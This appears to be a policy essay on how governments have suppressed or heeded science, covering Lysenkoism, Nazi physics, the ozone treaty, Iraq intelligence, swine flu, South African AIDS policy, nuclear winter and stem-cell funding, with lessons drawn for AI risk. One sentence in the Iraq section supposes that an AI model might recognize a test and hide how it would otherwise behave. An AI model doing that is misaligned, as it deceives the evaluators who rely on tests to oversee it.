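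Popular accounts usually say that the Soviet state dismissed or imprisoned more than 3,000 biologists, citing books by the historians Vadim Birstein and Valery Soyfer. An older and vaguer count, the closest to an official one, comes from Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed the Academy of Sciences' commission on the history of Soviet genetics. He wrote that 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, lost their jobs in autumn 1948 alone. He put the total at "several thousands", but included people who were only demoted or who lost a leadership post. Kris Yotam's wiki gives an estimate of 300 for geneticists alone. The 3,000 figure is therefore believable for all biologists whose careers suffered after 1948, but much too high for geneticists who lost their jobs.

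These figures exclude the earlier terror. At Vavilov's plant institute alone, at least 10 leading researchers were shot or died in prison, 12 more spent years in prison or exile, and over 26 lost their jobs. Borinskaya and colleagues compare this with a count of two biologists murdered and 39 dismissed in all of Nazi Germany.

Teaching recovered slowly. No Soviet author published a genetics textbook between the session and 1963, while molecular biology was taking shape abroad.

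The harm to farming is harder to measure. Collectivization, grain seizures and drought did much more than Lysenko to cause the Soviet famines often blamed on him. The famine of 1932–33 came before he had much power, and the postwar famine, which killed about two million people, came before the ban. The hunger made his promises attractive. After 1948 some plant breeders kept using genetics and lied about it. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had bred a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods, told the session that he owed it to Michurin. *Uma breve história da biologia soviética sob o lysenkoísmo* (Franciscon and Franciscon, 2025) describes geneticists who learned to express their own ideas in Lysenko's vocabulary, until one of his followers accused them of "Mendelizing Michurin", after Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics. It also suggests that Lysenkoism helps explain why communist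 countries missed the West's great rise in crop yields. That is plausible, but collective farms and a hard climate also held yields down, and nobody can say how much of the gap Lysenko caused.

By appearing to accept the official doctrine, these breeders saved some good work. They also made the doctrine look better than it was, because a reader of Soviet journals would have thought they all believed in it.

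### How the ban ended

After Stalin died in 1953, his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, also believed Lysenko's promises, but he loosened censorship and had fewer people arrested, which made it easier for scientists to object. In October 1955 over 300 of them signed a letter to the party leadership demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology. Three biologists had drafted the letter, now known as the "Letter of three hundred", but the most influential signatories came from other fields. They included the physicists Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg, and leading figures of the nuclear and space programmes. Khrushchev reportedly called the letter outrageous. Lysenko still lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy, though he remained Khrushchev's adviser.

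In 1956 and 1957, several Soviet physics institutes opened genetics laboratories. The physicists had money and political standing that biologists had lost, and they had a professional interest in genetics because radiation causes hereditary damage. A new Institute of Cytology and Genetics opened in Novosibirsk at about the same time. For some years, geneticists worked in physics institutes while Lysenko's followers ran biology departments.

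Lysenko lost official protection when the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. In 1965 a commission concluded that he had conducted his research unreliably, but the people he had promoted kept their posts. The official who had chaired the 1948 session led the Lenin Academy from 1965 to 1978, and scholars who looked into the affair risked prosecution or exile until the mid-1980s. Borinskaya and colleagues note that the Russians who have recently tried to restore Lysenko's reputation all studied from textbooks by his followers. One of their books was published in 2014 with money from the Ministry of Culture. Many of these people seem sincere, which fits the earlier point about younger experts who learn a forced answer as if it were a finding.

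### Physics in Nazi Germany

Two Nobel laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, wanted the Nazi state to adopt a "German physics" that rejected Einstein's theory of relativity, and much of quantum theory, as Jewish. The government was sympathetic, and in 1937 the newspaper of the SS, the Nazi elite guard, called the physicist Werner Heisenberg a "white Jew" for teaching modern theory. Heisenberg appealed to the SS chief, Heinrich Himmler, whose family knew his own. Himmler had him investigated for about a year and then cleared him.

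The Nazi regime never made Lenard's "German physics" its official doctrine, though his side won an important appointment in 1939, when Munich gave its chair of theoretical physics to a man who had published nothing in the subject. A year later, at a debate in Munich, the movement's representatives had to accept that relativity and quantum theory were part of physics. By 1942 leading physicists were warning ministers that American physics had pulled ahead, and Heisenberg held a senior post in the German nuclear project.

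German science suffered anyway because, from 1933, the government dismissed Jewish scholars and political opponents from the universities. Einstein never returned from abroad, and many of the best physicists emigrated. Economists have since estimated how these losses affected research. The state did this damage by removing people, and almost all of it would have happened without Lenard's writings. A government can therefore wreck a field without banning any theory.

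### Soviet physics and cybernetics

From December 1948 to March 1949, a Soviet committee planned a conference of 600 delegates that, according to Borinskaya and colleagues, would have condemned quantum physics and relativity. The organizers postponed it several times, and it never met. The one reason Borinskaya and colleagues give is the military value of nuclear research. The timing fits, because the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the bomb's designers relied on the theories that the conference would have attacked.

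Alexei Kojevnikov, a historian of Soviet science, is less sure that the subject matter decided the outcome. In the Russian version of his paper on these disputes, he writes that the struggle in physics was mainly between institutions and personal rivals, and had little to do with theory. In *Games of Stalinist Democracy*, the English version, he argues that the disputes followed rituals borrowed from party meetings. Officials invited criticism of a book or doctrine without saying what they wanted to hear, so participants had to guess, and the result depended on how skillfully each side handled the debate. In 1947, nearly 50 philosophers spent more than a week criticizing a textbook that they knew Stalin disliked, without knowing what he disliked about it. On this view, the bomb gave physicists an advantage, but they still had to use it skillfully.

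Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, went from disgrace to favour in the Soviet Union in under ten years. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the field in 1948. In the early 1950s Soviet journalists and philosophers attacked it, and a 1954 philosophical dictionary called it a reactionary pseudoscience. Meanwhile, the military was building computers whose designers used many of the same ideas under other names. In 1955 the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev, who signed the letter against Lysenko that year, and Alexei Lyapunov joined the military computer specialist Anatoly Kitov in defending cybernetics in the country's main philosophy journal. By 1961 the Communist Party's programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism.

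Official support for cybernetics in the Soviet Union also caused problems. Economists, linguists and biologists applied the label to all sorts of projects because it now attracted money, and it no longer indicated much about the quality of the work. The support did help geneticists, some of whom published in Lyapunov's cybernetics series when biology journals were still closed to them.

### Genetics in East Germany and China

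After 1948, other communist states came under pressure to follow Moscow in adopting Lysenkoism. Hungarian scientists began to criticize it in 1953, while in Romania it lasted until the mid-1960s. It hardly took hold in East Germany, where Borinskaya and colleagues could name almost nobody who tried to prove it, apart from one researcher who worked on salamanders.

Hans Stubbe, a plant geneticist who headed both a large research institute and the country's agricultural academy, did much to protect East German research from Lysenko's theories. His institute used tomatoes to test Lysenko's claim that grafting one plant onto another changes what the plant passes on to its offspring, and found no such effect. East German scientists could also meet colleagues in West Berlin until the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Some school textbooks, however, taught Lysenko's theories as late as 1964.

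In China, officials stopped open discussion of classical genetics for several years after the revolution. In August 1956 they reversed themselves and called a symposium in Qingdao, where geneticists and Lysenko's supporters argued as equals. The geneticist Tan Jiazhen remarked there that the Chinese had dared to criticize Lysenko once the Soviets had started to. Geneticists could teach and do research again afterwards, but the symposium gave scientists no protection from the next campaign, and the same authorities were soon persecuting scientists of every kind.

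### What separated damage from survival

Every field that fared well had a powerful defender, who usually suffered for it. *President of Stalin's Academy* (Kojevnikov, 1996) reports that physicists saw Sergei Vavilov as an ideal administrator, who found them money and kept politics out of their laboratories. In August 1948 he publicly accepted the doctrine of Lysenko, who had helped to destroy his brother, and promised to eliminate "reactionary-idealistic biology". In his diary he called it all sad and shameful. In return, the Academy of Sciences could carry out its own purge, and it lost fewer staff than the universities did. It is hard to say whether the bargain was right, but it shows that an official's public statement can be worthless as evidence and still do some good. Even Zhdanov, who ran the party's own science section, was helpless once Stalin had made up his mind.

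The Soviet state cared at least as much about grain as about the bomb, but physics survived because a bomb was easier to test than a farming method. No report could hide for long whether a bomb had exploded. Harvests depend on weather, soil and labour, a new variety takes years to judge, and the people who reported on Lysenko's methods had reason to fear him. He could always blame sabotage and make another promise. A test therefore protects a science when it is quick and hard to fake, and when failure embarrasses the people in charge more than it endangers the person who reports it.

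Foreign contact clearly helped Stubbe's colleagues, but it does not reliably protect scientists. Geneticists abroad condemned Lysenko at their congress in Stockholm a few weeks before the 1948 session, and this did not help Soviet geneticists, because the Cold War made anyone with Western friends suspect. The discovery of the double helix helped more. Borinskaya and colleagues say it made the absurdity of Lysenko's ideas plain even to people outside biology, which probably helps explain why so many physicists signed the 1955 letter against him.

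Recovery depended most on how severely governments had punished scientists. In Poland, the authorities kept the geneticist Wacław Gajewski away from students but let him keep a job at Warsaw's botanical garden. Poland dropped Lysenkoism in 1956, and by 1958 Gajewski had founded the country's first genetics department. The Soviet Union could also reopen laboratories, but it had shot or starved many of the people who would have led them.

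### How far these cases apply to AI

The historical record is biased toward disasters, so a reader who knows only Lysenko's case in genetics will overestimate how often official pressure ruins a science. Kojevnikov points out that between 1947 and 1951 the Soviet party claimed great ideological successes in philosophy, genetics, linguistics, physiology and political economy. In linguistics, Stalin's intervention silenced a revolutionary anti-Western doctrine and restored the traditional method that scholars abroad accepted. Kojevnikov also judges that many of the dozens of smaller disputes had little effect on scholarship. The linguistics case doesn't justify the method, though, because Stalin used the same power in genetics and happened to choose better in linguistics.

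The evidence can also understate a campaign's effects. In Lithuania, memoirs by scientists of the period suggest that the Lysenkoist campaign barely touched them. Blažytė-Baužienė (2010), in *Lysenkizmas ir Lietuva*, remarks that changes to a syllabus or a thesis topic could easily have seemed minor to people living through mass arrests and deportations.

Historians also disagree about how far ideology drove Lysenko's rise. Borinskaya and colleagues stress Stalin's wish to subordinate science to ideology and think that by 1948 Lysenko was bound to win. Siegelbaum, like Kojevnikov, holds that experts could not know in advance which side the party would choose. Stalin's cuts to the speech are evidence against the simplest explanation, that Marxism required rejecting genes. So is the farm crisis, which would have made a promise of quick harvests attractive to almost any government. Franciscon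 and Franciscon think that Lysenko was a fraud who used ideology to protect himself, and that Stalin had personal reasons to distrust genetics, since he was a Georgian shoemaker's son and his country had just fought the Nazis, who had used it to rank races. The dispute matters for AI because a government without a strong ideology can still fall for a convenient answer. An official who badly wants economic growth, or to look tough on a frightening technology, is open to the same kind of promise Lysenko made.

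The comparison between Soviet genetics and AI risk is weakest on evidence. Geneticists had strong evidence when Stalin overruled them in 1948. Nobody has comparable evidence on whether advanced AI will escape human control, so a government that picks a side today might be right, and it may take years to find out. A test explosion can show whether a bomb works, but there is no acceptable equivalent for an AI takeover.

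AI researchers also have more choice of employers than Soviet geneticists did. The Soviet state owned every laboratory, so a geneticist dismissed by the ministry could continue the work only at a friendly physics institute. Companies do most of the leading work on AI, and a researcher who loses a government post over a finding can join a company, university or nonprofit. No democratic government has threatened to imprison anyone for an opinion on AI risk. This should make a Lysenko-style collapse very unlikely in the United States or Britain. But companies can also discourage findings that hurt their business, so a scientist who moves from a ministry to an AI developer may not become freer to say that AI is dangerous. Physicists sheltered Soviet genetics partly because they gained nothing from Lysenko's doctrine. Researchers on either side of the AI risk debate would need hosts with similarly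 little stake in the answer, and these are scarce because so much of the field's money comes from firms that sell the technology.

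## Historical cases where governments adopted or dismissed a warning of catastrophe

A government weighing AI risk has to respond to a warning of great harm before anyone can prove it right or wrong. Other governments have faced such warnings, and the table sorts five cases by how the state responded and how the warning turned out.

| Case | What the government did | Did the warning hold up? |
|---|---|---|
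| Ozone depletion, United States, 1987 | Adopted it | Yes |
| Iraq's hidden weapons, United States, 2002 | Adopted it | No |
| Swine flu, United States, 1976 | Adopted it | No pandemic came |
| AIDS, South Africa, from 1999 | Dismissed it | Yes |
| Nuclear winter, from 1983 | Moscow promoted it; Washington called it possible but kept its policy | Scientists still disagree |

None of the five famous cases in the table shows a government dismissing a warning that proved false. Such dismissals must be common, but historians rarely write about them, so the table can't show how often warnings should be believed. The cases do show how officials treated people who disagreed, what happened to the evidence, and how quickly anyone corrected a mistake.

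### Ozone depletion

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica and linked it to CFCs. Formal talks on a treaty began in December 1986.

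President Ronald Reagan's administration was split over deep cuts in CFCs. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted them, while the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, led a group of officials who opposed them, according to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). In early 1987 Hodel's allies reopened the scientific question. Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow, asked in a memo whether the administration had ever decided that the evidence justified a phase-down. The Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* reported that Hodel also proposed a campaign urging people to wear hats, sunglasses and sunscreen, which he saw as a possible alternative to curbing CFCs. Environmentalists and other officials attacked the idea within hours. Time's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan* reported that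 he retreated, calling it only one of several options.

The Council of Economic Advisers, which had doubted that CFCs should be regulated, did much to break the deadlock. In May 1987 it estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. It estimated that a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, and thought that worthwhile too. These estimates were far less precise than they look, because they depended on forecasts of chemistry and cancer over generations. But even if the benefits of the first step had been ten times smaller, they would still have far exceeded the costs. The source of the estimates also mattered, because in Morris's model advice has the most influence when it goes against the bias the listener suspects, and these economists were not suspected of favoring regulation.

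Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not have the answers, but by 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Nobody knows exactly what persuaded him. Secretary of State George Shultz had lobbied hard, and his department warned that without a treaty the courts would make the EPA cut CFCs in the United States alone, which would hurt American firms. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, later told Time that Reagan was especially supportive once it was clear that businesses backed the treaty and that substitutes would find a market. Much of the case for the treaty did not depend on certainty about ozone.

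Nobody silenced Hodel's side. Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the cabinet council and seems to have sympathized with Hodel, insisted on hearing every view, although Shultz complained that the argument was endangering the talks. The White House chose not to publicize Reagan's decision, perhaps to spare the losers embarrassment, and Hodel kept his post. Research also continued while diplomats were finishing the treaty. In August and September 1987, scientists flew aircraft through the Antarctic ozone hole and gathered measurements that firmly tied it to chlorine.

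About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It let the parties change the limits by vote as evidence came in, and they have revised it eight times, according to ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections. Every country has now ratified it. In 2022 a scientific assessment sponsored by the United Nations found that the ozone layer was on course to recover within decades. Scientists can tell that the treaty worked because they can measure ozone and chlorine. A government that acted on a warning about AI and then saw no catastrophe might have nothing comparable to measure, and critics could reasonably ask whether there had ever been a danger.

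### Iraq's weapons and the written dissent

President George W. Bush's case for invading Iraq rested largely on the claim that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. The most authoritative statement of this claim was a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how the procedure for these estimates allows for disagreement. One officer manages the draft, specialists from each agency comment on it, and then they meet to argue over the text. An agency that cannot persuade the others may write a dissenting footnote. The draft then usually goes to outside experts, and the final version summarizes their views. This typically takes three to six months, but in 2002 it took 19 days because senators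 wanted the estimate before they voted on the war. The managers skipped the outside experts, and one manager later told the committee that they would only have been "an amen chorus".

US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Three of them recorded objections in the declassified summary, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research wrote that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a full nuclear effort, and called the reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Energy Department, which had its own technical experts on uranium enrichment, thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for enrichment. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq had designed its small drones mainly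 to spread germs or chemicals.

All three were right on those points. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country, found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991, and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. In 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, published its report. In its *Case Study* of Iraq, the commission called the agencies' main assessments "all wrong" and said they had got almost nothing right except the range of Iraq's missiles.

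But the dissenters were also partly wrong. The State Department's bureau believed that Iraq had at least a limited nuclear effort. The Energy Department agreed that the programme was under way, even though it rejected the main evidence for it. No agency objected in the summary to the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The agencies dissented mostly where they had their own expertise and otherwise accepted one another's judgments, much as people do in an informational cascade.

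The written dissents hardly affected the public argument. Vice President Dick Cheney had already called the tubes "irrefutable evidence" in a speech that September (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, 2004, *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*). One week before Congress voted, the CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two texts and found that the public version dropped many of the qualifications and did not name the agencies that disagreed. Readers could not tell from it that the Energy Department's technical experts rejected the nuclear explanation for the tubes.

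The WMD Commission blamed analysts for letting a reasonable hypothesis harden into a presumption, not for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new ones were also for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. If analysts would treat any result as a sign of hidden weapons, the result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence. People who test AI models can make the same mistake. A model that behaves well may be safe, or it may have recognized the test and be hiding how it would otherwise behave, so a worried official could treat both good and bad results as proof of danger.

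Almost all the information about Iraq's alleged mobile germ laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. People inside the intelligence agencies had developed serious doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003. Nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove questionable material from his speech.

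Investigators disagree about how much political pressure contributed. The Senate committee and the WMD Commission both found no evidence that it had changed the judgements on weapons, and the analysts denied that it had. The analysts' denials are weak evidence, because an analyst who had given in would also have reason to deny it. CNN (2004) reported that senators on the committee were divided on the question. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate suggests undue influence but does not prove it.

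The Senate committee did document pressure on a related question, Iraq's links to al-Qaeda. An analyst working for the Pentagon's policy office wrote that readers should ignore the CIA's interpretation of its own evidence, and her superior sent this critique to the secretary of defense. A senior CIA official asked analysts drafting one paper to "lean far forward". Someone then complained to the CIA's ombudsman for politicization, a post the agency had set up in 1992. The paper still described critical gaps in what the CIA knew. Analysts mostly believed what their superiors wanted to hear about weapons, but this case suggests that they could resist pressure where they had doubts of their own.

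The correction was thorough, but it came in 2008, when the war was in its sixth year. The Senate committee's chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said then that the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. The footnotes at least gave investigators a dated record of who had doubted what. The scientists who advised the US government on swine flu in 1976 left no record as clear.

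### The swine flu pandemic that did not come

In early 1976 flu killed a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratory tests found a virus related to the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. The virus made 13 men ill and may have infected 500 recruits, but nobody found it spreading anywhere else. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the government's response from interviews and files.

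On 10 March the committee that advised David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), met to discuss the virus. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but none argued for a figure aloud. Few expected a severe one. Sencer then wrote a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread flu and mentioned the toll of 1918. On 15 March, after meeting Sencer, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote that according to projections the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". If there was a 2% chance of a pandemic, and a 2% chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918, the chance of that outcome was 1 in 2,500. Within five days of the meeting, Mathews was describing as certain a severe pandemic that few committee members had expected, although no superior had asked anyone to exaggerate.

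On 24 March President Gerald Ford gathered scientists at the White House and asked for a show of hands on vaccinating the whole country, and every hand went up. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who preferred to speak privately. One of the experts later regretted not telling him to hold off until they were sure the threat was real. Many of the scientists assumed that Ford had already decided and the meeting was for show, but he sincerely wanted their views. An official can therefore get false unanimity without wanting it. That evening CBS News, whose sources included CDC staff, reported that some doctors and officials thought the plan premature but were afraid to say so in public.

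The organizers had not invited Russell Alexander, the adviser who had urged caution most strongly. He wanted the government to make the vaccine but store it unless the virus reappeared. He had asked what evidence would make officials switch from one plan to the other, but nobody had answered. Martin Goldfield, New Jersey's epidemiologist, made a similar argument on national television. A senior colleague who agreed with much of it told him that it was "time to close ranks", and the profession had still not forgiven Goldfield two years later. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, backed the plan in March but turned against it in June because no more cases had appeared. Health officials scorned him afterwards. None of these men went to prison or lost a laboratory, but their treatment would have taught younger scientists to keep quiet.

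Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. In November a Minnesota health official, Denton Peterson, told the CDC about a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and occasionally fatal disease, but the CDC showed no interest in a single case. Within about a week reports had come in from three states. The CDC surveyed neurologists, and on 16 December the government suspended the programme. The CDC's data later showed that vaccination raised the risk of the disease 11-fold, to about 1 in 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death. That implies about 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people vaccinated against a pandemic that did not occur.

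The experts' estimates may still have been right, since events with a 10% chance usually don't happen. Even at odds of 1 in 2,500, a pandemic that would kill a million people has an expected toll of 400. By the later figures, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 100. Making the vaccine was therefore a reasonable bet, but the government made a mistake by committing in March to inject people with it when it could have waited for a second outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg blame Sencer for combining several decisions into one with a single deadline.

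They advise officials to ask Alexander's question before they commit themselves: what evidence would make us change course, and to what? They also want officials to publish their assumptions. A government could do this for AI by announcing which test results would lead it to tighten or relax its rules. That would guard against the error of the Iraq analysts, who could explain away any contrary evidence.

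### AIDS in South Africa

By 1999, almost all scientists had accepted for more than a decade that HIV causes AIDS. Trials had shown that antiretroviral drugs prolong patients' lives and make mothers less likely to infect their babies. That year South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, said that one of these drugs, AZT, was toxic and that his government would not provide it. He later questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, he also described the drugs as a Western effort to weaken his country.

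South African president Thabo Mbeki presented himself as a defender of dissent when he wrote to foreign leaders in April 2000 on behalf of the few scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS. He compared the pressure on them to the apartheid government's treatment of its opponents. John Stuart Mill would have agreed that they should be free to publish. But Mbeki also controlled the public clinics, and he could have defended that freedom without basing the clinics' policy on their theory.

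The Durban Declaration, published in *Nature* in July 2000 just before an international AIDS conference in Durban, called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS clear-cut and exhaustive. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed it. Mbeki's spokesman said that if it reached the president's office, it would end up in the dustbin. The organizers had asked people who worked for companies not to sign, which removed an obvious reason to discount the signatures. The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI had no such rule, and the heads of leading AI companies signed it.

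South Africans who worked for the state had more to lose than the foreign signatories. Provincial officials dismissed Thys von Mollendorff, a hospital superintendent who had let a charity give antiretrovirals to rape victims at his hospital. The Medical Research Council found that AIDS had become the country's leading cause of death, and in 2001 the government held up the council's report until newspapers obtained it.

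Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, estimated the harm done by the policy by comparing the number of people who received drugs with the number who feasibly could have. In 2004, about 320,000 South Africans died of AIDS. Fewer than 10% of those in need were getting treatment, and the researchers judged that 40% could have been, given falling prices and foreign aid. Applying the gap of 30 percentage points to the 320,000 deaths gives 96,000 avoidable deaths. The same calculation for each year from 2000 to 2005 gives a total of 334,300. The researchers also estimated about 35,500 avoidable infections among babies, assuming 60,000 infections a year and that the drug nevirapine prevents 47% of them.

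The drugs do not cure AIDS, so a "lost life" in this study means someone who died an average of 6.7 years early. The estimated total depends mostly on how many people South Africa could have treated. The main estimate assumes coverage could have reached 50% by 2005, well below the 85% in Botswana and 71% in Namibia, but those countries have much smaller populations. The total falls to 226,800 if South Africa could have reached only 40%, and rises to 503,300 at 70%. Assuming about 50,000 fewer AIDS deaths a year, Chigwedere and colleagues report 240,000, though their yearly figures imply closer to 280,000. They changed only one assumption at a time, and the total would be under 200,000 if coverage and deaths were both at the low end.

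The economist Nicoli Nattrass instead compared South Africa with its own Western Cape province, which defied the national policy. She estimated that about 343,000 deaths could have been prevented between 1999 and 2007, according to *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*, a summary on the campaign site AIDSTruth. Her estimate covers a longer period than the other one, and the Western Cape is richer than most provinces, so the two totals agree less closely than they seem to. Still, both estimates are in the hundreds of thousands.

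Campaigners, judges and one province corrected the policy from outside the national government. The Treatment Action Campaign, a patients' group, sued, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide nevirapine to pregnant women with HIV. A national treatment programme followed and reached 23% of those in need by 2005. Mbeki had rejected a finding that scientists had tested for years, so his case is a poor guide to handling a claim as unsettled as catastrophic AI risk. It is more useful as an example of how to limit the harm when a leader gets the science wrong, because the people who limited it had legal powers or budgets he did not control.

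### Nuclear winter

Of the five warnings, nuclear winter is the most like the warning of an AI takeover, because nobody can fully test it without causing the disaster. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would start enormous fires, whose smoke could block sunlight. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues, known by their initials as TTAPS, published estimates of the effect on climate in *Science* in December 1983. They estimated the smoke from a range of possible wars and fed it into a simple model that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to supply warmth. They found that after a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures far from the coasts could fall to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, if aimed at cities, could have similar effects.

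Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, nearly two months before the scientific paper appeared, and he argued for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Critics such as the physicist Edward Teller thought he had claimed more than the evidence supported. In 1982, managers at the NASA research centre where three of the TTAPS group worked had reportedly made them withdraw a talk on the subject from a scientific meeting.

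In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran a three-dimensional model in 1983 and also found severe cooling. Soviet officials cited the nuclear winter theory abroad as an argument against American weapons, while the Soviet warhead stockpile grew until 1986. Few Soviet scientists criticized the theory in public, but dissent was dangerous, so their agreement was weak evidence for it. Mikhail Gorbachev said years later that the models had spurred him to act on disarmament. That may be true, though leaders like to give flattering reasons for their actions. Aleksandrov disappeared while visiting Madrid in 1985, and his fate is unknown.

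In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter was possible and concluded that the United States therefore needed a strong deterrent and the missile defences Reagan already wanted. The Soviet Union had also accepted much the same warning and used it to support its existing policy. Governments that accept warnings of catastrophe from AI could likewise treat them as a reason to race to develop it.

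American scientists corrected the nuclear winter theory openly. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the federally funded National Center for Atmospheric Research, published results from a three-dimensional model in which winds and the warmth of the oceans softened the effect. Summer temperatures at northern mid-latitudes fell by about 12°C in the model. They thought a global apocalypse very unlikely but still expected terrible damage to harvests. TTAPS reduced its estimates in 1990. The next year Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming in Asia. The smoke stayed too low in the atmosphere to do that, and he later admitted his mistake.

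Scientists did little research on nuclear winter between the end of the Cold War and 2007, when Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Stenchikov, who had moved to the United States, studied it with a modern climate model. They found that smoke from a full war between the United States and Russia would rise into the upper atmosphere, stay there for years and cool the world by an average of 7 to 8°C. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that more than five billion people could die in the famine after such a war.

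Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, disagreed in 2018. They modelled the fires from a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small bombs, and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to wash it out. Robock's group replied that Reisner's group had modelled an area with too little to burn. A reader could suspect Reisner's result because of his employer, or Robock's because he campaigns against nuclear weapons, but neither fact is evidence of how high the smoke would rise. Studies of large fires in cities and forests could answer part of that question.

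Governments have been slow to ask scientists to assess the effects of nuclear war. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel to study those effects. Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

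## Statistical studies of research under political restriction

Historical cases show that a government can wreck a field, but they rarely show how much research a milder measure, such as a condition on grants, prevents. Economists have tried to measure this loss. Most of it consists of papers that nobody wrote, so economists have to estimate how many the field would have produced if the government had left it alone.

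### Counting papers that nobody wrote

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's 200 or more cell types. Researchers had to destroy embryos to obtain them, and in August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support work only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still develop new lines with private or state money, but anyone who also held a federal grant had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories. The policy was much milder than a ban and opened the way to the first federal grants in the field.

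*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates the effect of the Bush administration's 2001 stem-cell policy by comparing American with foreign research in two fields, stem cells and RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. Like human embryonic stem cells, RNA interference was an American breakthrough of 1998, and biologists thought it about as important, but the policy did not restrict it. The second field was needed because America's share of world science was shrinking anyway, so American stem-cell research could have lost ground to foreign laboratories even without the policy. Counting American stem-cell papers before and after 2001 would reveal little, because the field was young and growing everywhere, and the number could rise even if the policy held it back.

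Furman and colleagues started with 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy and 51 on RNA interference. Laboratory scientists nearly always cite the work they build on, so citations to these papers show who was following them up. For each year to 2007, Furman's team counted the citing papers and sorted them by whether the main contact author worked in the United States.

Suppose that before 2001 American and foreign laboratories published equal numbers of follow-up papers on both stem cells and RNA interference, and that afterwards they still did so on RNA interference. If foreign laboratories then published 100 follow-up papers on stem cells, one would expect about 100 from American laboratories. If only 41 appeared, about 59 would be missing. Furman and colleagues found a gap of 59% for 2002 and 2003, using a statistical model that also allowed for each original paper's age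 and popularity. The gap was already 51% in 2001. It averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Rich universities recovered first. The 25 leading American universities had an average shortfall of about 33% and almost caught up within a few years, while other American institutions had a shortfall of 46% and recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments also promised money, but none handed any out until New Jersey did in December 2005, after the recovery had begun. After 2001, the policy had no visible effect on the papers American scientists wrote with colleagues abroad.

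The estimate measures a gap between countries, so it would overstate what American science lost if Britain or Singapore expanded its research because the Americans were hesitating. Papers also take six months to a year to appear, so a policy announced in August 2001 can hardly explain that year's shortfall. The more likely cause is the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold. Furman and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate the effects of the policy from those of the uncertainty.

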